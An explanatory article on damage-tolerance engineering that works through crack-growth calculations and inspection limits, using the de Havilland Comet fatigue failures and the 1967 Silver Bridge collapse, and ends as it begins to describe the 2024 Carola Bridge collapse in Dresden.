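# Damage tolerance and inspection intervals: how engineers manage hidden cracks and corrosion, and whether AI has an equivalent

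## How hidden cracks and corrosion end in sudden failure

Damage tolerance is a way of keeping a structure safe by assuming that it has cracks from its first day of service. Engineers calculate how fast a crack would grow under the expected loads and schedule inspections often enough to find it before the part breaks. The method is used mainly for aircraft, whose metal is under high stress because they have to be light. Traffic, water and salt also cause hidden damage in bridges and buildings.

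Engineers need damage tolerance methods because cracked metal can break without warning. An overloaded steel beam with no crack usually sags before it breaks, because the metal yields, meaning that it stretches permanently. A cracked beam may break without sagging first. Johnson explains in the textbook chapter *Fracture of cracked members* that yielding normally sets the strength of a ductile metal, but a crack can make the same metal break in two at a lower load.

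### Where a crack starts and why nobody notices

Fatigue is cracking caused by repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. In an airliner's fuselage the main repeated load is cabin pressure, which stretches the skin once per flight cycle (one take-off, pressurisation and landing). Gusts bend the wings far more often. On a bridge, every heavy lorry that crosses bends the girders slightly.

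Cracks start where the local stress is highest, and holes raise it a great deal. For an elliptical hole in a wide plate, Johnson gives the stress at the end of the hole as 1 + 2a/d times the stress far away, where a is half the hole's length across the direction of pull and d is half its width along it. The ratio is 3 for a round hole and 7 for an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, and it grows without limit as the hole narrows to a slit. So a round rivet hole is already a weak spot, and a scratch or burr at its edge makes it worse.

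Cracks start early in real structures. The U.S. Air Force's *Damage Tolerant Design Handbook* (2002) is a standard reference, available on the website of AFGROW, a crack-growth program. Its section *Introduction to Damage Concepts and Behavior* describes tests under simulated flight loads in which cracks soon started at holes and sharp corners, then grew for about 95% of the part's life. Many of the cracks that investigators found in service had started at tool marks and other manufacturing defects. The handbook therefore recommends treating a part's whole life as crack growth, with no time allowed for a crack to form. According to the handbook, this may seem too severe, but it has added little weight or expense.

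Each load cycle opens the crack and moves its tip forward by a tiny amount. The step gets bigger as the crack gets longer, so growth is slow for most of the part's life and fast at the end. This pattern is regular enough for engineers to calculate. According to AFGROW's *Damage Growth Concepts*, the growth may take twenty to thirty years of service, while the final fracture is almost instantaneous.

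Meanwhile the structure looks and behaves much as it did when new. Its residual strength, the load it can still carry with a given amount of damage, stays close to the original value while the crack is short and drops steeply only near the end. The aircraft flies normally until an ordinary load exceeds the residual strength. A safe flight shows that the residual strength was above that flight's loads, but not by how much.

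### The condition for fracture

Engineers cannot predict when the crack will suddenly spread just by calculating the stress at its tip. Elastic theory gives an infinite stress at the tip of a perfectly sharp crack under any load, however small. Real metal yields at the tip and blunts it, so the stress stays finite, but the theory still gives designers no usable number.

Fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks grow, avoids this problem by describing the stress around the tip. Straight ahead of the crack, at a small distance r from the tip, the stress is about K/√(2πr). K, the stress intensity factor, combines load and crack length into one measure of how severe the conditions at the tip are. A short crack under high stress and a long crack under low stress can have the same K, and then the metal just ahead of each is in the same state.

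For a crack in a wide sheet, with the pull at right angles to the crack, the formula is

K = σ√(πa)

where σ is the stress in the sheet well away from the crack and a is half the crack's length from tip to tip. The crack runs through the material when K reaches a value that depends on the metal, its fracture toughness. With toughness written as Kc, the critical half-length is

a = (1/π) × (Kc/σ)²

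Suppose the sheet has a toughness of 70 MPa√m, close to the 66 that Johnson lists for one ordinary steel and one titanium alloy. (The unit is stress multiplied by the square root of length.) If the stress in the sheet is 200 MPa at limit load, the highest load expected in service, the critical half-length is (70/200)²/π, or about 0.039 m. The critical crack is therefore about 78 mm long from tip to tip, roughly the width of a palm.

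The same formula gives the residual strength as the crack grows. At a half-length of 10 mm, the sheet can still carry 395 MPa, almost twice the limit-load stress. At 20 mm it can carry 279 MPa, and at 30 mm 228 MPa, which is only 14% above the limit-load stress. The crack is also growing faster at 30 mm than at any shorter length.

The critical half-length varies inversely with the square of the stress, so a stress 10% higher reduces it from 39 mm to 32 mm. The life falls by a much smaller proportion because the crack grows through those last millimetres quickly. According to AFGROW, changing the highest service stress by 10 or 20% does not normally alter the life much, as long as the everyday loads that drive the growth stay the same.

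In a narrow panel, K is higher than the simple formula predicts, by about 10% when the crack spans two fifths of the width, according to the correction that Johnson gives. For very short cracks, the formula predicts strengths that the metal cannot reach without yielding first. AFGROW's *Application to Fracture* compares the theory with Boeing's 1962 tests of wide cracked plates. The agreement was good where the plate broke at less than 70% of its yield strength, and poor for small cracks at higher stress. Toughness is greatest in thin sheet and falls to a steady lower value in thick sections, as AFGROW's *Fracture Toughness* explains, so a thick fitting can break from a shorter crack than a thin skin of the same alloy at the same stress.

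### Why a stronger steel can fail from a shorter crack

Strength is the stress a metal bears before it yields or breaks, and toughness is its resistance to an existing crack. Treatments that make a steel stronger tend to make it less tough, but in Johnson's table, AISI 4130 steel is both stronger and tougher than AISI 1144.

Designers choose a strong steel in order to use less of it, which raises the working stress. Suppose that the toughness in the example above falls by half, to 35 MPa√m, and the stress doubles to 400 MPa. The ratio Kc/σ falls to a quarter of its earlier value and its square to a sixteenth, so the critical half-length drops from 39 mm to 2.4 mm. The new steel is stronger in any ordinary test of an uncracked specimen, but a crack small enough to hide under a bolt head will break the part.

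Real alloys show the same effect to a lesser degree. According to Johnson, two common aircraft aluminium alloys are 2024-T351, with a yield strength of 325 MPa and a toughness of 34 MPa√m, and 7075-T651, with a yield strength of 505 MPa and a toughness of 29 MPa√m. If each is stressed to 60% of its yield strength, the critical crack half-length is 9.7 mm in 2024-T351 and 2.9 mm in 7075-T651.

Johnson also works through a small cantilever beam, 30 mm deep, in another aluminium alloy with a toughness of only 24 MPa√m. With no crack and a safety factor of 1.5, the beam may carry 2,075 N. Once an edge crack reaches 0.85 mm, fracture replaces yielding as the limit on that load. A 3 mm crack, a tenth of the beam's depth, reduces the permitted load to about 1,100 N by Johnson's formula.

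### Corrosion, alone and together with stress

Fatigue depends on the number and size of the loads. Corrosion, the chemical attack of metal by its surroundings, depends on time, moisture, salt and heat, and continues while an aircraft is parked.

General corrosion thins metal more or less evenly, which raises the stress under the same load. If the sheet in the example lost a fifth of its thickness, the limit-load stress would rise from 200 to 250 MPa and the critical half-length would shrink from 39 mm to 25 mm. Inspectors can often see general corrosion as dulling, powder or rust. When it is inside a joint, they may see only that the skin looks quilted, because aluminium corrosion products take up more room than the metal did and push the skin outwards between the rivets. The CAA's *Corrosion and Inspection of General Aviation Aircraft* (2017), guidance from the British aviation regulator,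 states that X-ray and ultrasound may reveal corrosion below the surface of an aluminium part without showing how much strength the part has lost, and that replacement may then be the only safe course.

Pitting is more local. The pits may remove hardly any metal, but each one concentrates stress as a small hole does and can start a crack in a highly stressed part.

Stress-corrosion cracking occurs under steady tension in a corrosive environment, without repeated loading. The tension can come from sources other than the structure's load, and the CAA lists stresses left over from heat treatment, badly fitting parts, and poor assembly. The cracks are hard to spot because they leave almost no powder or rust. They usually grow fast and can end in sudden, complete failure. High-strength forgings are especially prone to them. According to AFGROW's *Basic Information*, stress-corrosion cracking has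 a threshold below which it does not occur, so careful choice of material and detail can prevent it, whereas fatigue is difficult to prevent and engineers have to control it.

Corrosion fatigue is cracking under repeated loads in a corrosive environment. A US Army maintenance manual, *TM 1-1520-238-23*, describes two stages. In the first, corrosion and repeated loads produce pits and cracks within them. In the second, ordinary fatigue makes the cracks grow. Corrosion and repeated loads together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and no metal is completely immune.

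In service, one form of damage often leads to another. The CAA describes aluminium forgings and light-aircraft landing gear in which surface corrosion set off stress-corrosion cracking, which then led to corrosion fatigue and ordinary fatigue. A growth calculation based only on flight cycles would have missed the surface corrosion and stress-corrosion cracking.

### What inspectors can see

Most aircraft inspection is visual, ranging from a walk around the outside to a close look with panels off, using mirrors and magnifying glasses. For smaller or buried cracks, inspectors use non-destructive methods, which reveal a flaw without cutting the part. The sizes below are approximate best cases for hand-held equipment, taken from AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary* and converted from inches.

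| Method | How it works | What it finds | What it misses | Smallest flaw reliably found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | The inspector looks, sometimes with simple aids | Surface cracks, usually long ones; bulges, powder, rust | Anything under paint, sealant, a fastener head or another part | No general figure |
| Dye penetrant | A thin liquid seeps into the crack and shows up afterwards, in the fluorescent version under ultraviolet light | Cracks open to a clean surface | Cracks below the surface, or sealed by paint or smeared metal | 1.9–2.5 mm long |
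| Eddy current | A coil sets up small electric currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs them | Cracks at or just below the surface, including around rivet holes | Deep cracks; anything in a material that does not conduct | 0.8–1.0 mm long |
| Ultrasonic | Sound pulses pass into the metal and reflect off flaws | Internal cracks, and loss of thickness | Flaws in small, thin or complicated parts are hard to find | Equivalent to a drilled hole 0.8–1.6 mm across |

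Inspectors also commonly use magnetic particles, which gather at cracks in steel and other magnetic metals, and X-rays. X-rays show corrosion and internal gaps but can miss a crack that lies at the wrong angle to the beam.

Well-trained inspectors can find cracks as small as those in the table on some structures, in good working conditions. According to AFGROW, most routine inspections do not aim to find cracks this small, and inspectors have a high chance of finding a larger crack but can still miss it. In the tough sheet from the earlier examples, a crack becomes critical at 78 mm from tip to tip, and a penetrant can find it at 2.5 mm, which leaves a lot of growth in which to catch it. In the strong, less tough steel, the critical length is about 5 mm. A crack there would already be half that length when an inspector could find it with a penetrant, provided the penetrant could reach it.

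### Three approaches to design

*Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2011), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the approaches designers have used against fatigue.

**Safe life** means retiring or replacing a part after a fixed number of flights or hours, on the assumption that no dangerous crack will appear earlier. This approach doesn't require crack inspections, so safety depends on that number being right. If an inspection does find a crack in service, the FAA's view is that the part has probably already passed its safe life.

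In a **fail-safe** design, if one member breaks, the others carry the load until someone finds the break. The FAA has documented designs that engineers believed were fail-safe but that failed catastrophically because the first break was not easy to detect.

**Damage tolerance** means assuming that a crack is present and showing, by calculation and test, that inspection will find it before it becomes critical. A part can then stay in service as long as inspections find it sound. But once cracks turn up in a fleet, the FAA expects a new risk assessment, since other aircraft of the type probably have cracks that inspectors have not yet found. The response may be to inspect more often or to replace the part on every aircraft.

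## The de Havilland Comet: a fatigue test that gave false confidence

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in scheduled service, began carrying passengers for the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. De Havilland relied on the safe-life approach and expected the cabin to last about 10,000 pressurised flights, or ten years. By September 1953 a section of the cabin had survived 18,000 pressure cycles in a test. Early in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, one after 1,290 pressurised flights and the other after 900.

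Lord Cohen, a judge, led a public inquiry into both losses. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) contains the evidence and his conclusions.

### Why de Havilland expected a long life

Jet engines made economic sense only if the Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and weighed as little as possible. At that height, cabin pressure exceeded outside pressure by 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), or 57 kPa. The difference was about a third lower in most other pressurised airliners of the time.

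British rules required a cabin to take 1⅓ times its working pressure without lasting deformation, and twice its working pressure without bursting. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½ times its working pressure and tested it to twice. Its engineers believed that a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue at normal flight pressure. The Air Registration Board, which wrote the British airworthiness requirements, agreed.

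Engineers began to doubt this only around mid-1952, when the Comet was already in service. In June 1953 the Board proposed that makers apply 15,000 cycles at somewhat more than working pressure. The extra pressure allowed for scatter, the variation in fatigue life between structures built to the same drawings.

De Havilland responded that summer by testing a 26-foot front section of a cabin that it had already used for strength tests. Those tests had loaded the section about 30 times at up to twice working pressure and 2,000 times at just over working pressure. The company added about 16,000 cycles at working pressure, without the Board's extra allowance. The skin then cracked at the corner of a window, starting from a small defect. No Comet in service had made more than about 800 pressurised flights by then, so the margin appeared to be more than 20 to 1.

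### Two losses and the flights between them

Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London on the morning of 10 January 1954. About twenty minutes later, as it climbed through roughly 27,000 feet, a radio message from the crew broke off mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea near Elba, and all 35 people on board died.

BOAC stopped its Comet passenger flights at once. A committee of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board listed the possible causes: vibration of the control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, engine fire, weak window panels, and fatigue. They thought fire was the most likely. Their main fatigue concern was the wing, because a prototype's wing had recently cracked in a test, and because gusts load a wing far more often than pressure loads a cabin. De Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 test cycles had shown that the cabin was safe from fatigue.

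The committee had the fleet modified to address each suspected cause. Lord Brabazon, the Air Registration Board's chairman, wrote that the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, which advised the Minister, acknowledged that nobody had found the cause. It also said it could not rule out a common cause with the earlier loss of G-ALYV, which had broken up in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953. It nevertheless recommended a return to normal service, and passenger flights resumed on 23 March.

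Sixteen days later, on 8 April, G-ALYY broke up near Naples, close to the top of its climb to 35,000 feet, killing all 21 people on board. South African Airways was operating the flight from Rome to Cairo under charter. BOAC grounded the fleet again, and within days the Minister withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

G-ALYP passed a cabin pressure test at 11 psi, 1⅓ times its working pressure, two months before it broke up, and G-ALYY passed the same test less than two months before its loss. By the formula for a crack in a wide sheet, a cabin that holds at 1⅓ times working pressure has no crack longer than about 56% of the critical length at working pressure. The test is useful only if a crack takes a long time to grow from that length to the critical length, and nobody had measured how long that takes.

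The Court blamed no one for the decision to resume flights. When the Minister made it, only one Comet loss was unexplained, and no country routinely grounded a whole type for that. The committee had also worked carefully through its list of possible causes. But because of one test, its members did not seriously consider the cabin skin, and they did not ask whether the test section had been like the cabins in service.

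### The tank test of G-ALYU

The wreck of G-ALYY lay about 1,000 metres down, too deep to recover, so the investigation fell to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research centre at Farnborough. It had some wreckage from Elba and several intact Comets to work with. On 18 April its director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin under repeated loading. The cabin came from G-ALYU, which had made 1,230 pressurised flights.

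Engineers built a tank around the fuselage and filled the tank and the cabin with water at the same time, so that the weight of the water inside would not distort the structure. Pumps then forced more water into the cabin to raise its pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a burst does limited damage. If the engineers had used air, the burst would have been as powerful as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence of where it started.

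Each cycle represented one flight. The pumps raised the cabin to its working pressure of 8.25 psi and then released the pressure, while other equipment bent the wings to simulate gusts. About every 1,000 cycles, the engineers added a proving test to 11 psi. The cabin burst during one of these tests, at 10.4 psi, after 1,830 cycles in the tank and 3,060 pressurisations in all.

The burst started at a corner of the forward escape hatch on the left side. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been open for several cycles. The Court gave no weight to the higher pressure at the moment of failure, since a few more ordinary cycles would have had much the same result. The tank could not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of take-off and landing. Percy Walker, head of Farnborough's structures department, estimated that 3,060 cycles in the tank equalled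 about 2,500 flights.

| Structure | Pressurisations at failure | Share of the 10,000 expected |
|---|---|---|
| G-ALYY, lost near Naples | 900 | 9% |
| G-ALYP, lost near Elba | 1,290 | 13% |
| G-ALYU, burst in the tank | 3,060 | 31% |
| De Havilland's test section | about 18,000 | 180% |

### How an overload lengthened the test

After the burst, Farnborough engineers glued strain gauges to G-ALYU near the corners of its windows. The readings implied a stress of about 300 MPa at the edge of the skin at working pressure. De Havilland had calculated 193 MPa, but that was an average over a strip of skin two or three inches wide. The Court's technical advisers saw no contradiction between the two figures, but the average understated the stress that matters for fatigue, which starts where the stress is highest.

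De Havilland doubted the Farnborough figure, partly because of its own strength test. Doubling the pressure would have doubled the stress at the corner to 600 MPa. The alloy breaks at about 450 MPa, yet the test section had held. The advisers replied that the metal at the corners had yielded.

A simplified calculation shows how yielding affects later cycles. Suppose that the corner metal yields at 310 MPa and then stretches without taking more stress. At twice working pressure it stretches permanently, while the skin around it stays elastic. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding skin springs back and squeezes the stretched metal. The stress at the corner falls by the full 600 MPa, from 310 MPa of tension to 290 MPa of compression. The next cycle at working pressure adds 300 MPa, which brings the corner to only 10 MPa of tension. The stress still varies by 300 MPa, but almost entirely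 in compression, which holds a crack shut.

Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the true benefit would have been smaller. The benefit also depends strongly on the size of the overload. In the same calculation, a proving test to 11 psi, the highest pressure G-ALYU had received, lowers the peak stress in later cycles only from 300 to 210 MPa.

Hall proposed that the overload explained the long test life, and Cohen accepted this as at least part of the answer, while noting that direct proof was impossible. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a later review of the accidents, also attributes the long test life largely to the overload. There were other differences too. A stiff bulkhead closed the open end of the test section near the windows and may have changed the stresses around them. De Havilland also loaded the section with pressure alone.

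Robert Harper, the company's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he knew in 1953 that the earlier loadings might have lengthened the section's life. He thought the result covered the fleet by such a wide margin that this did not matter. The Court found his view reasonable given what was known at the time.

His reasoning depended on how much fatigue life can vary between cabins of the same design. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report, experience suggested that it could vary by at least 9 to 1 in structures under high stress. For aircraft that had made 800 flights, the test's margin of more than 20 to 1 would have covered that variation if the test section resembled a cabin in service. For the full 10,000 flights, the margin was only 1.8 to 1. If the test section happened to be the strongest of its kind, the weakest cabin could have failed at 2,000 flights.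 So one test could not have supported a 10,000-flight safe life, even without the overload.

The most serious doubt about the Court's finding also concerned scatter. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, argued that if 3,000 flights was a fair average life, two aircraft were unlikely to have failed from fatigue at around 1,000. Walker replied that the three failures lay within a range of just over 3 to 1, well inside what experience allowed, and the Court noted that a single test could not show whether G-ALYU's cabin was weak or strong. Tye could not name another cause, and he conceded that fatigue became the most probable explanation once investigators had eliminated everything else.

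### Where the cracks began

The wreckage from Elba gave more direct evidence. The Royal Navy searched the seabed with television cameras, which nobody had used for this purpose before, and by the end of August 1954 salvage crews had raised about 70% of the aircraft by weight. After the tank test, Farnborough's investigators reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some pieces clear, so they had trawlers search further back along the flight path. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows that covered the aerials of the aircraft's direction finder.

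Pieces of the cabin wall had left paint marks and scratches on the wing, in a pattern that made sense only if the wing was still whole when they struck it, so the cabin had burst first. The split ran along the top of the fuselage through corners of the two aerial windows. At one corner of the rear window, experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a countersunk bolt hole, which is widened at the surface so that the bolt head sits flush.

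At the opposite corner the break passed through a crack about 5 mm long in a reinforcing plate. Workers had accidentally made that crack during construction and, following normal practice, had drilled a small hole at its end to stop it spreading. No witness could identify fatigue there. Cohen was not certain which of the two had failed first, but thought the bolt hole more likely. He thought the fundamental cause was that the stress around the cut-outs was too high for a long life, since bolt holes and small flaws would always raise it further at some points.

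Bruno Jablonsky, a witness and engineer who made wooden propellers, argued that the skin cooled faster than the stiffeners glued to it, and that the temperature difference, which he suggested could reach 70°C, strained the glue until it failed. The Court rejected his theory. Flight measurements put the steady difference at no more than about 10°C, though he did not accept that they were representative of a climb. The glue in G-ALYU was also sound after 3,521 hours of airline service and the tank test.

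The Court found that fatigue had destroyed G-ALYP's pressure cabin. It gave no definite cause for the loss of G-ALYY, because there was almost no wreckage, but said the same cause was at least possible. It found no negligence by anyone in the loss of G-ALYP and no evidence of negligence in the loss of G-ALYY.

### Two mistakes in popular accounts

Engineers had studied metal fatigue for more than a century when de Havilland designed the Comet, although some accounts say that nobody knew about it. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017), an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, traces the first published work to Wilhelm Albert in 1837. Between 1949 and 1951, after the wings of some transport aircraft had failed early, aircraft designers also came to accept repeated-load tests of wings, but they did not realize that pressure cabins needed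 the same tests.

Square passenger windows don't fully explain the Comet failures. G-ALYP split at an aerial window in the roof and G-ALYU at an escape hatch, and nobody knows where G-ALYY failed. The passenger windows weren't quite square, since their corners had a radius of three inches. The shape of the openings still mattered, because a tight corner raises the stress. The stress is highest at the edge of an opening, but the cracks that destroyed cabins began at fastener holes a little way back from the edge, in thin skin that was already under high stress.

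### G-ALYR: how fast the cracks grew

The evidence on that point comes mainly from another Comet, G-ALYR, which Farnborough tested in the same way but under pressure alone. In *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) describe raising the cabin pressure from zero to 8.25 psi and back about once every 65 seconds, until the cabin had been through 11,319 cycles, including 747 flights in service. They repaired most cracks just before the cracks became dangerous, then continued the test.

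Cracks appeared at 16 corners of 11 openings, the first after 5,248 cycles. Every crack started at a countersunk rivet hole. The dangerous ones all began at the outer row of rivets, where the stress was perhaps half that at the edge of the opening, but the sharp edge of a rivet hole could roughly triple that stress.

A typical crack was about 6 mm long when the team first saw it and initially grew by about 0.05 mm per cycle. Most became critical at around 165 mm, after crossing one of the fuselage's circular frames, though several were close to running out of control at only about 75 mm. A crack at an escape hatch burst the skin at 70 mm. Another reached 180 mm and then tore through about 12 feet of fuselage in a single cycle. Frames riveted to the skin could slow a crack, and a crack that ran into a rivet hole in a frame stopped for a time, in one case for more than 1,800 cycles. Frames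 bolted only to the stiffeners had no effect.

Atkinson and colleagues concluded that the skin had used up about 90% of its life by the time a crack was 6 mm long. This is compatible with the Air Force handbook's estimate that cracks grow for about 95% of a part's life, because for most of that time the crack is too short to see.

The first crack they found was 5 mm long at 5,248 cycles and about to spread rapidly at 6,042, so inspectors would have had 794 cycles to catch it. But a crack in G-ALYU, which was under wing loads as well as pressure, grew two to six times as fast as those in G-ALYR. At those rates, inspectors would have had about 130 to 400 flights in service. G-ALYP made roughly 60 flights a month, so a crack could have gone from barely visible to fatal in two to six months.

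Even this estimate assumes that inspectors would have found a 5 mm crack. The Farnborough team knew which corners to check, had stripped off the paint, and watched the cracks grow through a periscope. They doubted that ordinary maintenance would have found cracks so early, and thought reliable detection would need special inspections, preferably with the cabin partly pressurised to open the cracks. No such inspections existed for the Comet, which relied on its safe life.

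### What changed

The Air Registration Board told the inquiry that it would require tank tests of complete cabins, with at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength and one for fatigue. According to the FAA, a revised British requirement of July 1956 called for repeated loading of a complete pressure cabin that engineers had not used for strength tests. This change removed the overload effect and the influence of artificial bulkheads, but scatter remained a problem because a maker could still afford to test only one or two cabins.

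De Havilland dealt with scatter mainly by lowering the stress. It promised to use thicker skin and to strengthen and redesign the windows and other cut-outs, so that a rivet hole or an accidental crack would no longer be dangerous. The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, the same month the Boeing 707 began flying the Atlantic.

Boeing and other makers had meanwhile adopted fail-safe design. The 707 had spare load paths and features to stop or turn a crack, somewhat as the riveted frames had held back cracks in G-ALYR. Its safety didn't depend on accurately predicting when the first crack would appear, which the Comet had shown to be very hard. But somebody still had to find the break in time, which didn't happen on a Boeing 707 in 1977.

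## The Silver Bridge: a critical crack too small to find

A crack in the Comet's skin was long enough to see for at least a hundred or so flights before it became critical, so a special inspection could in principle have caught it. In the Silver Bridge, which carried US Route 35 over the Ohio River between Point Pleasant, West Virginia, and Kanauga, Ohio, a crack in one of the steel bars became critical while it was still out of sight. The bridge collapsed on 15 December 1967, killing 46 people.

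### Two bars in each link

The bridge opened in May 1928 with a main span of 213 m and two side spans of 116 m. J. E. Greiner's company, which designed it, had planned to hang it from ordinary wire cables, but a chain of steel bars was cheaper. *Silver Bridge*, a history by the West Virginia Department of Transportation, describes each link as a pair of bone-shaped bars 51 mm thick, 305 mm wide and about 14 to 17 m long. The bars widened into a ring, or eye, at each end, and a steel pin 280 mm across passed through the eyes and joined each pair to the next.

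Chain bridges usually had more than two bars per link. *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)* (Griggs, 2022) describes three in Pittsburgh that had alternating groups of nine and eight bars, and one in Florianópolis, Brazil, that had four in each chain. The American Bridge Company, which made the Silver Bridge's chains, was able to use only two because its new heat-treated steel was so strong. The steel yielded at 517 MPa and broke at 724 MPa, and the design allowed a working stress of up to 345 MPa.

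By those figures, the second bar added little safety. If one bar of a fully loaded pair broke, the stress in the other would rise to 690 MPa, well above its yield stress and only 5% below its breaking stress. In a chain with four bars per link at the same working stress, the stress in the three remaining bars would rise to 460 MPa, below their yield stress.

The strong steel was also likely to break from a shorter crack. The stress was highest at the edge of the hole, which was the hardest place to inspect because the pin filled the hole. In 1903 a panel of engineers had preferred chains to wire cables for the Manhattan Bridge, partly because they thought inspectors could reach every part of a chain, but inspectors could not reach the inside of an eye.

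### The collapse

The crack began on the inside of the eye of bar 330, in the north chain, at the first joint west of the Ohio tower. It probably started at a small corrosion pit. Stress-corrosion cracking and corrosion fatigue then extended it, but National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators could not tell which contributed more to its growth. After 39 years the crack was about 2.5 mm deep.

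The formula for a crack in a wide sheet gives a rough idea of how brittle the steel was. If the metal at the edge of the eye was at its yield stress of 517 MPa, and a is the depth of the crack, then K was 517 × √(π × 0.0025), or about 46 MPa√m, when the bar broke. The formula overstates K for a shallow crack in a thick bar, so the true toughness may have been lower. A steel with a toughness of 66 MPa√m, like the ordinary one in Johnson's table, would have held at that stress until the crack was about 5 mm deep, which is still small enough to be hidden behind the pin.

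The bridge was full of rush-hour traffic when the bar broke at about 5 p.m. The temperature was near freezing, which made the steel more brittle than usual, according to Open University material that FreightWaves' *The deadliest bridge collapse in modern history* quotes. The NTSB's *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge* sets out what happened next:

1. The lower side of the eye split in a cleavage fracture, in which metal breaks along the planes of its crystals almost without stretching.
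2. The upper side, now carrying the whole load of the bar, stretched and tore. Bar 330 came away from the joint.
3. Its partner, bar 33, slipped off the pin, and the north chain parted.
4. The Ohio side span fell, and the collapse ran east towards West Virginia. Within about a minute both towers and all three spans were down.

The towers rested on rocker seats, bearings that let them tilt, so they relied on the chains to hold them upright. Of the 37 vehicles on the bridge, 31 fell with it, 24 of them into the river.

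Griggs quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the crack was large enough to explain the fracture at the calculated stress, without any jolt or other dynamic effect. The bridge had carried similar traffic for years before the crack grew deep enough to cause the fracture.

### Why more inspections would not have helped

West Virginia DOT records an inspection of the bridge in 1965, about $30,000 of repairs after it, two more inspections in the summer of 1967 and a visit by a maintenance engineer on 6 December, nine days before the collapse. According to Griggs, however, inspectors looked only at the outside of the chain.

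The crack in the Silver Bridge became critical before inspectors could detect it. The NTSB found that no inspection method available in 1970 could have revealed it without taking the joint apart. Inspectors could not do that while the chain was holding up the bridge, so even daily inspections would not have found the crack.

Griggs thinks that some of the techniques developed since might have found the crack, which would probably not have saved the bridge but could have saved the people on it. Ultrasound is the most plausible, because an inspector can send the pulses in from the outside of the eye. But even if ultrasound worked as well on an eyebar as it does under the best conditions, the crack would have had only a millimetre or two left to grow before the eyebar broke. Nobody knew how fast the crack was growing, so inspectors could not have said whether that growth would take one winter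 or ten years.

Inspecting more often would not have helped, which left three remedies. The designers could have used more bars per link. The NTSB concluded that with three or more, the failure of one bar might not have led to disaster. The designers could also have chosen a tougher steel or a lower stress, which would have made the critical crack larger. Or the owner could have replaced the chain before it failed, but only if someone had suspected that it was cracking. According to the NTSB, engineers in 1927 did not know that stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue occurred in this class of steel in ordinary rural air.

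Engineers using damage tolerance do not need that knowledge, because they begin by assuming a crack. An engineer who had assumed one in the eye and calculated its critical depth would have found that inspectors couldn't see it before it grew that deep. Engineers had the mathematics for this by the 1960s, but bridge designers were not using it. A West Virginia court later dismissed claims against the state, ruling that nobody exercising reasonable care could have foreseen the collapse. American Bridge and Greiner's firm settled in 1973 for $950,000.

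The calculation did apply to one other bridge, a twin that American Bridge had built from the same shop drawings at St. Marys, West Virginia, 75 miles upstream. The authorities closed it soon after the collapse. Everything inspectors could see was in good condition, but no inspection could show that the eyebars were sound. Griggs reports that engineers could not assure the public that the bridge was safe, and that it was later demolished.

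### The inspection law

The collapse led Congress to require the first national bridge inspection programme in the United States. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1968 required the Secretary of Transportation to set inspection standards for highway bridges, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) adopted the National Bridge Inspection Standards in April 1971. The standards required an inspection every two years for bridges longer than 20 feet (6 m), and more often for those at higher risk.

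A 1970 Act limited the inspection standards to the federal-aid highway system, which had about 165,000 bridges, and left out another 398,000. The NTSB urged the government to find a way to cover them all, and in 1978 Congress extended the standards to bridges on every public road. According to FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2022), an Act of 1987 added special procedures for underwater inspection and for fracture-critical members, the steel parts whose failure could bring down a bridge.

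The 2022 rule took effect that June and is the current version. FHWA's *National Bridge Inspection Standards* web page lists no later revision except a technical correction in September 2022. The rule changed three things that matter here.

Inspection intervals now depend partly on risk. Routine inspections are still usually two years apart, but a state may extend the interval to four years for bridges that meet set criteria, and to as much as six years for some bridges after a more detailed risk assessment. States can also shorten the interval, or inspect only the part of concern more frequently. FHWA estimated that the longer intervals would save between $131 million and $322 million over ten years.

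The rule also renamed fracture-critical members "nonredundant steel tension members". The new name fits the Silver Bridge's eyebars, since each was in tension and had no adequate substitute. TxDOT's *Nonredundant Steel Tension Member Inspections*, guidance from the Texas transport department, describes hands-on inspections, made from within arm's length, typically every 24 months. Inspectors may also use dye penetrant, magnetic particles or ultrasound. The rule allows at most 48 months between inspections of these members. *NSTM Hands-On Inspection Interval Assessment*, a research appendix on setting these intervals, notes that its risk model originally provided for intervals of up to 120 months.

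Inspectors must report critical findings (defects that need immediate action) to FHWA in writing, and states must report what they did about them.

These standards would not have saved the Silver Bridge, because an inspector within arm's length of joint C13N would have seen only the outside of the eye and the end of a pin. The standards help with visible damage, which is more common, although inspectors sometimes miss that too. Griggs credits the programme with identifying many bridges that were failing or likely to fail. But a two-year interval that applies to nearly every bridge cannot have come from a crack-growth calculation for each one, and for a part like an eyebar, only that calculation would show whether any interval is short enough.

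### Dresden's Carola Bridge

Early on 11 September 2024, about 100 m of the Carola Bridge in Dresden fell into the Elbe. Bridgeweb, a trade publication, reports that a passenger tram had crossed about twenty minutes before. Nobody was hurt.

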